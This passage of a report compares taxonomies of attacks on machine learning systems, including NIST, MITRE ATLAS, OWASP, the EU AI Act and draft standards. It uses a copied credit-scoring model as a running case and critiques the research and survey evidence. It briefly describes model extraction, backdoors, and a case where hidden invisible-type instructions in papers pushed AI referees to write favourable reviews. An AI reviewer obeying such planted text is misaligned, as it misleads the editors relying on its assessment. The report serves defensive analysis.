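The unintentional half of Microsoft's list is useful when nobody knows whether there was an attack. Suppose the lender notices that its model has started approving many loans that go bad. A fraudster may be evading the model, or a recession may have changed how applicants behave. Microsoft's list has entries for both, the second under "distributional shifts". NIST's taxonomy excludes ordinary inaccuracy by design, so an investigator who used it alone would have no category for the recession and might mistake it for an attack.

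In April 2025 Microsoft published a second taxonomy, for AI agents. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those that already existed in other AI systems. It supplements the 2019 list, which remains the better fit for a model that can only be queried.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The schemes described so far are voluntary, but Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act will bind providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers are broadly the companies that develop such a system, or have it developed, and sell it or put it into use under their own name. The article requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities and so alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for certain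 threats.

The Act names data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion", confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The last of these is a weakness instead of an attack. The other terms look familiar, but their boundaries differ from NIST's:

| Term in Article 15(5) | Closest NIST identifiers | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 | NIST divides it by goal and method |
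| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 | The Act refers to pre-trained components, while NIST also includes corrupt updates in federated learning |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | .022, .025 | Close match |
| Confidentiality attacks | .031 to .034, .038 | NIST calls these privacy compromises |
| No separate term | .014, .015, .018 | Energy-latency attacks and prompt injection |

Providers may still have to address the attacks missing from the Act's list. An injected prompt is arguably an input designed to make a model err, and the general duty to withstand interference covers more than the named examples. But a provider that used the list as its only checklist could easily overlook both.

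The lender's case is a "confidentiality attack", a term the Act doesn't define. It fits the list better than the general duty, because the competitor didn't alter the model's use, outputs or performance. Whether the competitor was "unauthorised" is also arguable, as it is with distillation. A competitor that posed as a broker is a clearer case than one that used its own name and broke the terms of its account. A cautious lender would treat both as covered by the article, since the same measures protect against both.

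Whether the article applies to the lender depends on what the model does. The Act treats systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, so a model that scores only companies would not qualify on this ground. A lender that built its own model is a provider and has to comply with Article 15(5), but if it bought the model, it is normally a "deployer" with other duties, and the seller has to comply with the article. The article places no duties on the competitor, so a lender seeking compensation would have to rely on its contract or on other law, such as trade secret law.

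None of this is binding yet. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the date to 2 December 2027, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation is (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. If the competitor copied the model this month, the lender could still record the case under Article 15(5), but could not have breached the article.

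Even after December 2027, a successful attack will not by itself prove that the lender breached the Act. The Act requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the lender would have to show what it had done to prevent and detect copying, and why it considered that enough.

### The draft European standard

Standards are meant to make that easier to show. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the postponement gives Europe's standards committee time to finish them. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless evidence shows otherwise.

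The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent this version, titled *Artificial intelligence*, to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026. It is organised around the Act's list of threats. For each threat, it sets out measures under the Act's five verbs, from preventing the attack to controlling its effects. It also includes a section on threats to generative models and requirements for testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning and of confidentiality.

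For the lender, the relevant clauses are 10.4, on measures against confidentiality attacks, and 11.6, on testing for them. The draft also settles whether the general duty covers copying a model, which leaves the model unchanged. It defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against attempts to alter a system or to "compromise its security properties", a phrase taken from the Act's preamble. Confidentiality is a security property, so the duty covers copying.

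The draft standard accepts that no provider can eliminate every risk. A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may choose another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is realistic, given how many defences have turned out weaker than they looked, but it means two lenders could both follow the standard and have very different levels of protection.

The draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity. It carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. The standards catalogue lists it as "Not Harmonized", with a publication date of 12 January 2027. That date may be optimistic, because the draft reached the comment stage more than eight months late. After publication, it would still have to appear in the Official Journal before it could give a presumption of conformity. Providers can use the draft for planning now,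 but should not claim to comply with it.

### ETSI and ISO

ETSI, a third European standards body, already has a finished standard for AI security, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard sets out 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to retirement. It grew out of a British government code of practice and is voluntary. It doesn't support the AI Act in the way prEN 18282 is meant to, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

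EN 304 223 sets requirements for organisations and doesn't classify attacks. The requirement closest to the lender's case is that developers who offer an interface to outsiders protect it against attacks. One suggested measure is to limit how fast anyone can send queries, which makes the model harder to reverse engineer. That would slow down the 5,000 queries but hardly affect an attack that needs only a few dozen.

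The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in force since 2023. Companies can be certified to it, but the certificate covers how they manage AI and provides no labels for attacks. ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to security threats against AI systems, would be a closer match. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone citing it should check their version's status.

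### The lender's case in each scheme

| Scheme | Label | Match |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2019 draft (withdrawn) | Oracle attack, extraction; confidentiality violation | Exact, but obsolete |
| NIST, January 2024 | Privacy compromise, model extraction | Exact, no number |
| NIST, March 2025 | Privacy compromise, model extraction (NISTAML.031) | Exact |
| MITRE ATLAS | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), with separate entries for access and harm | Exact |
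| OWASP, language models, 2025 | Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | **No exact match**: copying is one example, and the list is for language models |
| OWASP, agents | None | **No match** |
| OWASP, machine learning, 2023 draft | Model theft (ML05) | Near: also covers break-ins |
| Microsoft, 2019 | Intentional failure, model stealing | Exact |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Confidentiality attack | **No exact match**: broader, also covers leaks of training data |
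| prEN 18282 (draft) | Confidentiality attack (clauses 10.4 and 11.6) | **No exact match**: as broad as the Act |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirement to protect interfaces | **No exact match**: a duty, not a class of attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | **No match** |

NIST's Cyber AI Profile would place the case under Secure, which says whose job it is but not what kind of attack took place.

Anyone who knows the facts of an attack can find the right label in each row of the table, but most of the labels don't contain enough information to work out the facts. If the lender tells a regulator only that it suffered a "confidentiality attack", the regulator can't tell whether the competitor took a formula or the financial records of thousands of borrowers, or, therefore, whether the borrowers need to be told.

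Errors also build up when people translate one label into another without going back to the incident. Suppose a security team files the case as LLM10 because that entry includes model copying. A colleague who knows the entry mainly for overloaded services translates it into NIST's terms as an availability violation. A lawyer then finds no mention of availability in Article 15(5) and concludes that the article doesn't apply. Each step is understandable, but the lender ends up with the case recorded under the wrong security property and with the wrong legal advice.

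The lender can avoid this by keeping a short description of the facts and attaching the labels to it:

- What happened: someone with a broker's account sent 5,000 invented applications and trained a copy on the scores.
- What they obtained: a model that makes the same decision on 97% of new applicants, and no known personal data.
- Labels: NISTAML.031 (March 2025 edition); AML.T0040, AML.T0024.002 and AML.T0048.004 (with the ATLAS release); "confidentiality attack" under Article 15(5), not yet applicable.

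When NIST finalises its new edition or MITRE publishes another release, the lender can update the last line without investigating the incident again.

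## Checking how research papers use the classes

Researchers can define their own categories, so different groups could give the lender's copied credit model different labels. Anyone who compares two papers, or adds up their figures, has to check what each category contains.

### One attack in several categories

NIST's 2025 edition classifies copying a model through queries as a privacy attack. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that referee scientific papers, calls it an "exploratory" attack and puts membership inference in the same category. Huwyler's *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) lists it twice, as "oracle/extraction attacks" in the Adversarial domain, which also includes evasion, and as "model extraction/theft" in the IP Threat (intellectual property) domain. Its Privacy domain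 covers membership inference and leaks of personal data, but not model copying.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses "exploratory" as Barreno and colleagues did, in an older and wider sense that includes evasion.

Suppose a bank's testers carry out 20 successful attacks on its models: ten evasions, six model extractions and four membership inferences. The totals depend on the scheme:

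| Scheme | How the 20 attacks divide |
|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | 10 integrity, 10 privacy |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 evasion, 10 exploratory |
| Older meaning of "exploratory" | 20 exploratory |
| Huwyler | 10 to 16 adversarial, 0 to 6 IP threat, 4 privacy |

Two reports could both be right even if one counted half the bank's problems as privacy problems and the other counted a fifth. In Huwyler's scheme, an analyst who filed each extraction attack under both categories would record 20 attacks as 26 entries.

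The label also affects which control people choose. A privacy team may think of differential privacy, and a team responsible for "adversarial" threats may think of adversarial training, but neither defends against copying. "Exploratory" in the narrower sense is more helpful because it suggests monitoring queries, which can help against both extraction and membership inference, but it doesn't show whether anyone's personal data is at stake. "IP threat" suggests contracts and watermarks.

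Huwyler's scheme links each domain to types of financial loss, which for Privacy include data-protection fines. A company that used NIST's "privacy" label in that scheme could set money aside for a fine even though the copied model had exposed nobody's data.

Some surveys leave out a class. Wang and Luan omit classical evasion because others have surveyed it thoroughly, so the small number of evasion papers in their survey does not mean that evasion is rare.

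Incident counts need the same care. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents that a public database recorded between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chains for 7, which leaves nine for the other six domains. Huwyler concludes that academics concentrate on novel adversarial attacks while most real incidents are of other kinds. But the misuse domain includes attacks on models, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, as well as deepfakes, where the attacker uses AI as a tool, so the figure of 81 doesn't measure how often people attack AI systems. Model extraction may also go unreported because its victims may never notice it.

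Huwyler counts it as validation that all 133 incidents fitted somewhere in the scheme, but that isn't hard to achieve with categories this broad. A better test would be whether two people sorting the incidents separately put them in the same categories, and Huwyler gives no figure for that.

### Surveys and tests

Researchers use taxonomies to organise surveys, design tests and score risks. A taxonomy that works well for one purpose may work poorly for another.

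Surveys can use the classes to show where researchers have been working. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) built a database of published attacks and found that 56% of the publications concerned computer vision and 21% cybersecurity. Attacks on integrity made up more than 80% of the records, and attacks on availability 4%. These figures describe published research, so they would be a poor basis for dividing a security budget.

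A grid is more useful than a list for designing tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models into a grid by the attacker's target and technique, then checks which combinations existing benchmarks cover. The targets are getting past safety rules, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information and disrupting the service. They come from STRIDE, an established list of six kinds of security threat. The paper leaves out two of the six as irrelevant to attacks on a deployed model.

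For the first two targets, an attack counts as getting past safety rules if harmful output alone is enough for it to succeed, and as hijacking if the model has to act. Persuading an assistant to write a threatening email would be getting past safety rules, and making it send the email would be hijacking.

The paper also lists attacks separately by how researchers describe them. An attack published as a jailbreak can therefore appear in the grid as service disruption. Some cells are empty because nobody has published such an attack, although one seems possible. Those cells are good places for a tester to look. The grid leaves out attacks on training, so a model could pass a test in every cell and still contain a backdoor.

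### Scoring risk with FRAME

Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME for people who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. The system's owner picks one type of attacker and answers 33 questions, such as how easily that attacker could alter the training data and how much harm a wrong output would do. FRAME converts the answers about access and harm into numbers from 0 to 1.

Each attack on FRAME's list needs certain conditions. FRAME multiplies the owner's answers for those conditions and rescales the result to get a feasibility score. It then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments, giving more weight to closer matches. Leaving aside attacks that also work through physical objects, the calculation is

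risk score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

where impact rises with the number and severity of the harms. An attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.8 scores 5.76. If the owner rated the impact at 0.6, it would score 4.32. Extra rules set some scores to zero, for example when an attack needs confidence scores and outsiders see only decisions.

One of the systems they assessed ranks product reviews on a shopping site. The chosen attacker can post reviews by posing as a buyer. These were the five highest scores, along with FRAME's estimate of the effect of adversarial training:

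| Attack | Property | Score | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, by rewording reviews and watching where they appear | Integrity | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion, worked out on a substitute model | Integrity | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system, guided by its response times | Availability | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system, worked out on a substitute model | Availability | 2.737 | 2.737 |
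| Model extraction | Privacy | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The last column correctly shows that adversarial training helps against evasion but not against the other attacks, though it probably overstates the benefit. FRAME multiplies the old score by the 30% success rate after retraining, but the old score already includes the success rate before retraining. If attacks had succeeded 60% of the time before retraining and 30% after, the top score should halve to 2.99, and evasion would still rank first.

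The researchers tested FRAME on six systems. Developers and researchers who worked on each system said whether they agreed that FRAME's top threats were the most serious. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning also discussed the results and filled in a joint questionnaire. They rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average and recommended adding a question about the number of queries an attack needs.

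This is useful evidence that the rankings look sensible to experts, but it doesn't show that the rankings predict attacks. The specialists saw FRAME's answers before giving their opinions, and they answered as a group. A stricter test would have had each specialist rank the threats before seeing FRAME's answers, and would have compared FRAME with something simpler, such as the owner's guess.

Much of the score also depends on judgement. The owner chooses the attacker and rates the harm, and experts decided which conditions each attack needs. A language model extracted the success rates from papers, with an average accuracy score of 0.8 when the researchers checked 50 records by hand. The three lowest scores in the table differ by about 6%, so their order means very little. The success rate is the chance that an attack works if someone tries it, and FRAME does not include an estimate of how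 many people will try.

### Do practitioners use the classes?

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them large and in sensitive fields such as finance or healthcare. They presented a list of attacks and asked which would do the most damage. Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six and adversarial examples two. Votes for all the attacks add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to pick one. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject. Since the interviewers supplied the list, the ranking shows what worried people once they had heard of the classes, not whether they used the classes themselves.

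*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by asking 139 practitioners about their most pressing security challenges before mentioning any attack. Seven named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model stealing. General worries about data and ordinary security were far more common.

In the same survey, twenty-four people said that someone had got round their AI systems, but only five described attacks that this taxonomy covers (three evasions and two poisonings). Two of the evasions were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In a much clearer case of poisoning, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. As insiders, they could do this without any knowledge of optimisation.

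Their next survey asked about access instead of opinions. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see or change:

| Attack | What outsiders need | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | To alter training data and live inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | To see the model and alter inputs | 4.1% |
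| Black-box evasion | To alter inputs without seeing the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | To send queries and see outputs | 35.3% |

For each class of attack, some real systems were exposed, but research papers often assumed attackers could do more than most systems would allow. Most of the poisoning papers that the researchers compared with their survey altered 10–30% of the training data, which few respondents' systems would allow. The backdoor figure may still understate the danger, because almost half of the respondents adapted models that someone else had trained, and an attacker could plant a backdoor in those models.

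The researchers also found that the attacks in most black-box evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, while respondents tended to allow none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. A system with no limit is still open to an attack that takes 500 queries, so this mismatch matters less than it seems. The researchers reason similarly about model extraction and estimate that about 29% of the systems permit at least 100 queries.

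The 2026 study by Kakkad and colleagues adds little on this question. They gave 12 professionals a ten-minute online survey, recruiting some of them at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be much older than the paper. Eight people with experience of neural networks chose the most likely attack from descriptions: five picked poisoning, two evasion and one reverse engineering. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on AI, while those with a background in machine learning were not, but 12 people are too few to establish either pattern. For the academic half of the study, the researchers gave 15 students two hacking puzzles about training a chatbot on chosen data, and asked them whether puzzles are a good way to learn. The two groups answered different questions, so the study can't show how industry and academia differ, despite its title.

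The flaws companies agree to fix may be better evidence than survey answers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the policies of 264 AI vendors on reporting security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies addressed particular classes, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, 80% adversarial examples and 71% prompt injection, but only 27% jailbreaks. Some companies therefore use the classes to decide which reports they will handle.

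### Publications and real attacks

Researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in the six years to early 2021, according to *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021). Critics argue that a taxonomy built from such papers describes what researchers like to publish more than what attackers do. The best-known of these critics are Apruzzese and colleagues, whose phishing study found attackers cropping and blurring images.

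*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same criticism to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't inspect or query. Its claim that there is no evidence of real intruders using gradients cites Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't an independent finding. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

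Defenders of worst-case research reply that a gradient attack measures a weakness that people can exploit in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This search is much like the gradient method but less efficient. If a gradient attack can evade a detector with a tiny change, an attacker who keeps trying random changes may therefore also evade it.

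They can also point out that defences take time to develop. Grosse and colleagues conceded in 2022 that many of the settings researchers study are artificial, but said even these are hard to solve. Tramèr and colleagues copied commercial models in 2016, about a decade before Anthropic reported copying on an industrial scale. The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence when few organisations can detect them. In the 2020 interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that answered said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems.

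A recent case described by Wang and colleagues supports both sides. In mid-2025, it emerged that some scientists had hidden instructions in their papers telling AI referees to write positive reviews. These were real attacks on AI, and later experiments found that such text could raise a paper's scores, but the method was an ordinary sentence in invisible type.

The criticism is right about priorities. A large number of papers on an attack is no reason to defend against it first, and a laboratory success rate doesn't predict how often the attack will succeed in practice. The criticism is much weaker when applied to the classes themselves, because sabotaging labels is still poisoning and blurring a logo is still evasion.

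### A checklist for readers

1. Threat model: what does the attacker want, know and control? Look for numbers, such as the share of training data altered or the queries sent, and ask whether a real outsider could manage them.
2. Property broken: is it confidentiality, integrity or availability, and for whom? If the paper says "privacy", check whether the attack exposed anyone's personal data.
3. Baseline: how did the system perform before the attack, and how would it perform under attack without the proposed defence? For a risk score, ask whether it beats a simple guess.
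4. Attack strength: did the researchers adapt the attack to the defence, and did the altered file, message or web page still do its job?
5. Evidence of real use: did a criminal do this, did researchers demonstrate it on a working system, or has it succeeded only in a laboratory?
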